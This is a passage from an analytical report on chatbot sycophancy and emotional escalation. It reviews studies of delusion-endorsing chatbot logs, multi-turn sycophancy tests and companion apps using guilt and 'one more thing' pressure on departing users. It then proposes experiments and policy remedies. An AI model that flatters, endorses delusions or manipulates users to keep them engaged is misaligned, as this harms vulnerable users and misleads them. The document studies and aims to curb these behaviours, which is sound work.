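which leaves no room for a chance 7.4 times as high. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 52% they are about 1.07, and 7.4 times that is 7.9, which corresponds to a chance of about 89%. So the chatbot became roughly 1.7 times as likely to express romantic interest, although 52% probably overstates the usual chance because romantic messages come in clusters.

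This pattern suggests that the chatbot was following the user's lead, since its romantic message came soon after the user had shown strong interest. A chatbot that was escalating should have turned to romance when the user's interest faded. The study couldn't have detected that because it had no code for a user losing interest.

The chatbots may not have been just following the users' lead, though. The comparison is between messages that came after a romantic one and all the messages in the data, including those from people who mostly discussed physics. Almost every message in a romantic role-play is romantic, so the chatbot might have continued in the same way whatever the user had just written. The chatbots also sent far more romantic messages than the users did (45,086 compared with 24,678), which is hard to explain if they were only echoing the users.

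After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The analysis compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, so having more messages left means the whole conversation was longer. Romance may keep people talking, but the result would look the same if long conversations tended to turn romantic.

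The sample can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found participants through a support group, publicity and journalists, and left out logs with no sign of delusions. Two people account for 48% of the messages. The researchers also didn't code ordinary users' conversations for comparison, so GPT-4o may have been just as encouraging to everyone else. The codes record whether a message is romantic but not how romantic it is, so the totals wouldn't show a steady climb from "I love you" to a wedding plan.

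### How chatbots sustain what users start

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users from the same project to separate following from continuing, though for delusional claims and not for emotional intensity. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so. Its influence then fades:

influence after n turns = β × e^(−λn)

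where β is the initial strength and λ is the speed of fading. The researchers estimated both numbers for each direction of influence.

| Direction of influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until half has gone | Average influence over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot (following) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages (continuing) | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
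| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

Influence is measured in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A delusional message from the user at first influences the chatbot more than four times as strongly as one of the chatbot's own, but within two turns it has less influence. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's own earlier messages had the most influence on what it said. Users tended to start sudden shifts, which the chatbot then kept going.

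Romance may well work the same way. In one log that Moore and colleagues describe, a user writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character. The chatbot wrote love letters in that role, and the user fell in love with it. Another user pasted the same ritual message into one new conversation after another, which restored the chatbot's sensuous, mystical personality. A user can thus carry a tone from one conversation into the next.

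Users became more likely to endorse a delusion after the chatbot had done so, and the results show no sign that this response faded. However, the model gives every delusional message the same initial strength, however many came before it, so it couldn't have detected habituation. The data are also observational. If a user pastes in a long document about cosmic awakening, both sides may keep returning to it, and the model could attribute the document's effect to their influence on each other.

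### Does sycophancy grow with the number of turns?

Several tests in which researchers wrote the user's messages, to control what the user said, found more sycophancy later in a conversation. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that models that already went along with a user's bias in a single exchange did so more as the biased messages continued.

*FIGS* (2026) tests models in conversations with five user messages. A judge model quotes the sentence that shows a failure most clearly. Only 6% of the sentences quoted for sycophancy came from the first reply, and between 57% and 63% came from the last two. If failures were equally likely at every point, those shares would be 20% and 40%. For the most severe failures, the first reply's share was just 1%. But the judge can pass over an early, mild failure when a later one is clearer. The simulated users also apply more pressure, flatter the model more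 and reveal more about themselves as the conversation goes on, so a model that only reacted to these changes would produce much the same figures.

Longer conversations don't always make models more sycophantic. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested whether models would accept false medical claims and varied how much fake evidence the user offered.

| Fake evidence from the user | Sycophantic in one turn | Sycophantic over several turns |
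|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Models were sycophantic more often over several turns than in a single turn. However, extra evidence made them more sycophantic in a single turn and less so over several turns. Perhaps repeated citations gave the models something specific to check and reject. If sycophancy depended only on how hard the user pushed, the extra evidence should have shifted it in the same direction in both settings.

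*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found still more mixed results with models that answer questions about images. It looked for sycophancy in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Pressure over several turns multiplied the odds of sycophancy by about 2.4 on a set of pathology questions and lowered them on the other sets. For Grok 4.2 Reasoning, the odds were about 41 times higher in a single turn than over several.

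These tests measure agreement, which can grow without any rise in emotional intensity. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) uses 500 five-turn conversations and records when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply. That is closer to a real argument, but it makes it harder to tell a model's own drift from its reaction to a more skilful opponent. The simulated users argue, flatter or confide, but they don't get bored, so the tests don't show whether a model would escalate to regain a user's interest.

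### Does stored memory make chatbots more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real users' chat histories to test how memory affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit. In every conflict, Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person was at all at fault.

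Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile summarizing what the conversation revealed about the student. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
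| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short summary of the user had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from. The summary came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Llama's results are less reliable than the other models' because it produced gibberish with 38% of the students' conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

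Filler conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the student, also raised sycophancy, by 15 points in Llama and 9 in Gemini. This was more than half the increase from the real conversations. Part of the effect therefore came from having any long conversation in context, rather than from following a user.

Another part of the study does suggest that models follow the user. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics, their explanations moved closer to a student's views only if the model could infer those views from the conversation.

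Jain and colleagues compared some history with none, rather than two weeks with one, so these results don't show sycophancy growing week by week. A typical history also consisted of questions about coursework, cooking and travel, with few emotional appeals that a student could have tired of. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses invented users to vary the stored profile and the earlier conversation independently, which better separates the possible causes.

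### Companion apps with built-in progression

Intensity can also rise because a designer planned it. Some companion apps borrow relationship levels from video games. If an app gave users points for every message and unlocked pet names at level 5 and declarations of love at level 10, its transcripts would show the same steady rise in emotional intensity whether users were delighted or bored.

The designer may have had boredom in mind, since a new level gives people a reason to continue when the old one has lost its appeal. But the app itself doesn't respond to users' fading reactions. The company would introduce an optimizer if it ran A/B tests on how many messages each level should take. If users tired quickly, faster promotion might do better in those tests, and a fixed schedule would start to reflect habituation.

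Emotional pressure can also appear suddenly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. The researchers checked the app's reply for pressure, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a character grabbing the user's arm.

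PolyBuzz used such pressure in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never used it.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a farewell keep people chatting, in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. After a plain goodbye, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When the chatbot said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than a plain goodbye did, but not as long as this one.

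Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time or messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. A system scored on messages sent would count all of these conversations as successes, but one scored on whether people return might not, because a later experiment found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app.

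These appeals aren't escalation in response to habituation, because they came after four exchanges in a fresh conversation, too early for a user to have grown bored. People also say goodbye for many reasons besides boredom. The contrast with Flourish suggests that the pressure reflects the companies' choices, but De Freitas and colleagues could see only the apps' messages, not what caused them. A designer may have written an instruction to delay departing users, or a model may have learned to do so from romantic fiction or from training on users' reactions.

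### One exchange, three explanations

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that she has fallen out with her sister, and it replies that this sounds painful. She thanks it warmly and tells it more. By its tenth reply, the chatbot says her story has moved it to tears. Maya answers "ok", and the chatbot then tells her that no one has ever understood her the way it does.

The chatbot may have been matching Maya as she opened up, which could explain the rise up to the tenth reply. Matching can't easily explain the last reply, which became more intense just after Maya had cooled. The chatbot may have been continuing the tone of its tenth reply, or it may have been trying to win back her attention. Researchers could test these explanations by changing one part of the conversation, keeping the rest the same, and having the chatbot rewrite the last reply many times.

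| Change to the conversation | If the chatbot continues its own tone | If it follows the user | If it escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya writes "yes, that's exactly it!" instead of "ok" | The last reply stays about the same | It becomes more intense | It becomes milder |
| The chatbot's earlier replies are all plain | It becomes much milder | It stays about the same | It is milder than before but still a step up from the plain replies |

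Even if the system replied more strongly to "ok" than to "yes, that's exactly it!", we still wouldn't know why Maya said "ok". Her dinner may have been ready, or she may have found the tears creepy. If she had got used to sympathy, her reactions should have weakened over several similarly warm replies, and a change such as a joke should have revived them, as the mouse revived the cat's response to the bell.

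The chatbot might also have learned from human writing that people who go quiet need comforting. Running the same test on the model before and after its training on users' reactions would show whether that training taught it to respond this way.

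## How a developer could detect escalation and weaken the incentive

Rewriting one of Maya's messages would show how a chatbot treats a user who has become less enthusiastic, but not whether months of warmth caused the change or whether each round of training makes the chatbot warmer to win back users like her. To find out, a developer has to control how warm the chatbot is to people over a long period and track how they respond.

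### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a company can set its chatbot's warmth from 0 to 10 and randomly assigns new users to one of three groups for a year.

In the fixed group, warmth stays at 5 and the chatbot keeps using the same few compliments and jokes. In the rotating group, warmth also stays at 5, but the company regularly replaces these with new kinds of friendly remark. In the retrained group, warmth starts at 5, and every month the company retrains the chatbot on that group's latest hearts and lets the training raise or lower warmth.

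In every group, the company gives about one reply in fifty a random warmth between 2 and 8 instead of the usual setting. Its ordinary logs would make warmth look more popular than it is, because a trained chatbot gives its warmest replies to the users most likely to enjoy them. With these random probes, the company can plot reactions against warmth in the first month and again in the sixth, and see whether the best-liked level has moved.

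The level of warmth people react best to matters more than their average reaction. If reactions to every level fall equally, people are tiring of the chatbot in general, and more warmth would help no more than it would have before. If people who have used a chatbot with a warmth of 5 for six months now react best to 7, the company has a new reason to raise the warmth.

| Explanation | Fixed group | Rotating group | Retrained group | Best-liked warmth in the probes |
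|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Reactions fade | Reactions fade | Warmth keeps rising as reactions fade | Moves up |
| Variety is enough | Reactions fade | Reactions hold up | Content changes more than warmth | Stays about the same |
| Users already wanted more warmth | Reactions hold steady | Reactions hold steady | Warmth rises once, then levels off | Stays the same, above 5 |
| Preference amplification | Reactions grow | Reactions grow | Warmth keeps rising | Moves up, with no loss of reaction at 5 |

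The result could well be mixed. For example, reactions might fade half as fast in the rotating group as in the fixed group, which would mean that people were tiring partly of the phrases and partly of the warmth.

The retrained group is the hardest to interpret, because training may take several rounds to reach a level of warmth that people wanted all along. The company could run a second retrained chatbot that learns only from people in their first week, who haven't had time to adapt. Google similarly used fresh one-day groups to measure what users had learned about ads. If habituation drives the rise, the chatbot trained on long-standing users should end up warmer than the one trained on newcomers. If both level off at the same warmth, the better explanation is that people already wanted it.

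Kirk and colleagues have in effect run the fixed group, at five levels of warmth, for four weeks. The rest of the design would need many more people if it relied on hearts. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate would require about 350,000 probes at each level of warmth in each month compared. Someone who receives 600 replies a month would see 12 probes, spread over seven levels, so each group would need roughly 200,000 people. That is feasible for a large company but not for a university. Ratings after each conversation provide far more information per person, which is why the Kirk trial needed only about 2,000 people.

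The probes could also change what they measure. A sudden very warm reply might revive a user's reaction to the ordinary ones, as the mouse did for the cat, so some users in each group should receive no probes. The company should also count the people who leave, because those who tire fastest may leave first. It should grade warmth with the same model and instructions all year. If it updated the grader along with the chatbot, warmth might appear to level off only because the new grader gave lower scores to equally warm replies.

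### Why short tests mislead

Suppose the company adopts a warm chatbot only if users find it at least 8 points more engaging than a cold one, because warmth has drawbacks. In the Kirk trial, the warm chatbot's advantage was 11 points in the first session and 4 in the twentieth. The company would therefore adopt it after testing users in their first session, but not after testing them in their twentieth.

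Most tests average their results over the whole test, which hides the decline for longer. The results below assume that the advantage falls in a straight line between those two figures.

| Length of test | Advantage in the last session | Average over the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 sessions | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 10 sessions | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| 15 sessions | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 20 sessions | 4.0 | 7.5 |

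The advantage drops below 8 points in the tenth session, but a test of fifteen sessions, or three working weeks, still passes if the company judges it by the average advantage. The company would do better to judge the final week alone and check whether the advantage is still falling.

The warm chatbot is still ahead after a month, so the short test does harm only when the company weighs warmth against something else, such as a loss of accuracy. In that case, the test makes warmth look almost three times as valuable as it is to an experienced user.

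### Long-term comparison groups

A company can catch slower changes by keeping some users, known as a holdout group, on an unchanged product. In *Better Feeds* (2025), Moehring, Cooper and colleagues recommend that platforms start a new holdout every year, run each for at least twelve months and publish the combined results. Platforms would report how many people remain daily users after one, six and twelve months, ask people about their experience, and track possible harms. The holdout group would receive only updates meant to prevent immediate harm, such as changes that reduce suicidal thoughts.

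Moehring and colleagues want the holdout group to be big enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point. If 40% of users stay for a year, that takes about 38,000 people in each group, a tiny share of a large platform. But detecting the same difference among the heaviest 1% of users, who are among those most at risk, would take a random holdout of 3.8 million people. They therefore suggest oversampling heavy users and minors.

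Holdouts can also be misleading. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout, its recommendations get worse, and the current product looks good by comparison. A company could let this happen on purpose, which is one reason Moehring and colleagues want independent audits. The problem would be severe with chatbots, because a year-old model may be worse at answering questions. Users might prefer the new version for its competence while disliking its manner. A better holdout would receive every improvement in ability but keep the old level of warmth, perhaps by using a steering vector or fixed style instructions.

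Some companies have published long-term holdouts, though Moehring and colleagues say that most remain undisclosed. They mention two that ran for years, one at Meta that withheld advertisements and one at Twitter that withheld personalized feeds. Neither involved a chatbot. The correlation Han and colleagues reported between hearts and retention covers only a person's second week with a chatbot. If people adapt by 5% per session, someone who chats every weekday has adapted only about 40% of the way by the end of that week.

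A holdout detects a problem without removing its cause. The company still has to act on the result, and its staff may have reasons not to. Moehring and colleagues point out that technology companies often tie pay and recognition to quarterly or yearly targets, and would therefore also require platforms to disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that build recommenders.

### Rewarding delayed ratings

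The most direct remedy is to ask people later whether a conversation was worth having. A chatbot could ask on Thursday about Monday's conversation, and the company could train on the answers instead of the heart reactions users gave at the time.

The model by Anwar and colleagues helps show when this would work. They assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. Suppose honest criticism of a business plan scores 8 for lasting value and 2 for immediate appeal, like the documentary in the earlier example, and flattery scores the reverse. With a weight of 0.3 on lasting value, flattery wins in the moment by 6.2 to 3.8. If the weight rises to 0.7 by Thursday, criticism wins by the same margin. But if it rises only to 0.45, flattery still wins, by 5.3 to 4.7. A delay therefore helps only if the person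 reflects enough to reverse the order, which isn't guaranteed.

People also can't take into account consequences they haven't discovered yet when they rate a chatbot. Someone who hears on Monday that their business plan is brilliant may still believe it on Thursday and give the chatbot full marks, months before the business fails. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks weren't enough to put people off the sycophantic chatbot, so there is little reason to expect that delaying ratings by a few days would expose flattery.

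Delayed ratings are scarce as well. Platforms that survey users typically ask a small fraction of them and train a model to predict how the rest would answer. A chatbot trained on those predictions could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often.

### Rewarding retention

Rewarding retention seems to be a natural way to correct short-sightedness, because a user who tires of flattery can leave. It also penalizes some kinds of manipulation, such as the farewells that made people more inclined to stop using companion apps.

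But return visits measure wanting, which can grow while liking falls, as it did with the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The subject of conversation had a similar effect. People who discussed emotional topics reported relying on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, for example by wanting to talk to it about their problems between sessions. The gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the last, even as they found the conversations less and less helpful by comparison. A system that learned to bring people back might therefore steer them toward talking about their problems. Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks of use.

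Kirk's participants were paid to return, so we can't tell from the trial how many would have come back on their own. In a hypothetical case where wanting does bring people back, two versions of a chatbot each start with 1,000 users. Three months later, the company asks the remaining users whether they are glad to be using it as much as they do.

| | Still using it | Still using it and glad |
|---|---|---|
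| Moderate version | 400 | 320 |
| Clingy version | 450 | 270 |

A company that rewards retention keeps the clingy version of the chatbot. Counting only the users who say they are glad is a better measure, because it leads the company to keep the moderate version. Moehring and colleagues suggest a similar approach that combines records of heavy use with surveys about regret and lost sleep. Users' answers can still be biased, because a chatbot that has talked to someone every night for three months has had many chances to shape how they respond.

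Retention metrics also count some successes as failures. A person who uses a chatbot to get through a divorce and then stops because they no longer need it looks the same in the data as one who left in disgust.

### Counting reactions only when a reply is helpful

A company could ignore a heart unless the reply also passed a test of helpfulness. Meta's method was less strict because Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so the same reply didn't have to do well on all three of hearts, helpfulness and safety. But they recommend separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety whenever their heart predictor is used to approve new releases.

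If a reply needs a helpfulness score of at least 7 before a user's heart reaction counts, a gushing reply that gets the facts wrong receives no reward. This removes the incentive to trade accuracy for charm. Among replies that score 7 or more, though, the most charming one is still rewarded most. If users stop reacting to its charm, the developer still has the same reason to add more in the next release. Since warmth barely affected helpfulness ratings in the Kirk trial, a very warm chatbot could pass this test as easily as a reserved one.

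The test may also be biased. If the judges who score helpfulness prefer replies that take their side, as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery will help a reply pass. The test is weakest in casual chat and relationship support, where it is least clear which replies are helpful.

### Capping intensity

If users like a warmth of 5 best, a company loses little by forbidding anything above 6, and the limit stops warmth from escalating past that point. The company would have to enforce the limit for each user, because a cap on the average could miss extreme cases. If 98 out of 100 users receive a warmth of 4 and two receive 10, the average is only 4.12.

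An optimizer may well settle just under the limit, as happened with Facebook's borderline posts, and then escalate in some way the cap doesn't cover. A chatbot with a cap on how warmly it praises can still praise more often, hint at secrets, or make a quarrel with a sister sound like a betrayal. The company would need to measure several kinds of intensity at once, and it couldn't cap any it hadn't thought of.

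A fixed cap also allows a slow rise beneath it, so a user's chatbot could double from 3 to 6 over a year without exceeding the cap. The company could instead limit how far the level moves, for example by keeping each user within one point of their first month's level unless they ask for something different. This would target escalation more precisely than a cap, but it would also lock in whatever level a new user started with.

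### Letting users set the tone

A warmth control lets users decide how warm the system should be. Similar user controls on social media have had modest results. Moehring and colleagues report that few people use alternative feeds that are hard to find, existing controls often seem to change little, and default settings always matter more than optional ones. They suggest offering the choice at sign-up and again at later milestones, when it is more likely to feel relevant.

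Users who do find the control may escalate by themselves. If someone gets used to a warmth of 5 and moves the slider to 6, then 7, the chatbot has only applied the setting, but the result is the same as an optimizer would have produced. Users may also choose badly, like the people who wanted a massage without breaks. A company could make this worse by using every slider change as training data and raising the default to match.

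The slider would at least help show whether people habituate to warmth. If most people set it once and leave it, the level of warmth they prefer is probably stable. If they keep raising it, and those who started with warmer chatbots raise it from a higher level, habituation becomes a much more plausible cause.

### What California law requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. The law does not limit emotional intensity.

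An earlier draft of the bill would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). The rule on rewards would have covered compliments that arrive unpredictably, like the light the rats worked hardest for. Neither rule is in the final law.

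In September 2026, California replaced its chatbot provisions for minors with a much stricter statute, named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from using "excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context" with children, telling them they need to return often, or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. Chatbots also mustn't claim to have emotions or simulate romantic interest in a child. Most of these duties begin on 1 July 2027.

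The default settings may do as much against escalation as the rule on flattery. Unless a parent changes them, they switch off push notifications and limit children to an hour at a time and two hours a day, which enforces some rest. They also switch off memory between conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16. Without memory, a chatbot can't detect that a child's reactions have faded over several weeks, so it can't make its replies more stimulating to compensate.

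The law doesn't directly address a gradual rise from one release to the next. Suppose a chatbot's praise becomes slightly warmer every month for two years. Each compliment may be a defensible response to what the child just said, even if the chatbot's overall manner by the end would have seemed absurd at the start. Companies must assess the risks before they release a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, but a small monthly change might never count as substantial. Independent audits are due by 2029 for existing chatbots and every two years after that. They could reveal the trend if auditors compared old replies with new ones, but none of the duties that National Law Review lists requires this comparison.

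A company must either check its users' ages or treat everyone as a child, so adults would get these protections only if their chatbot provider chose not to check. Other adults have only the disclosure and suicide procedure required by the 2025 law, and a chatbot could comply with both while growing warmer every month.
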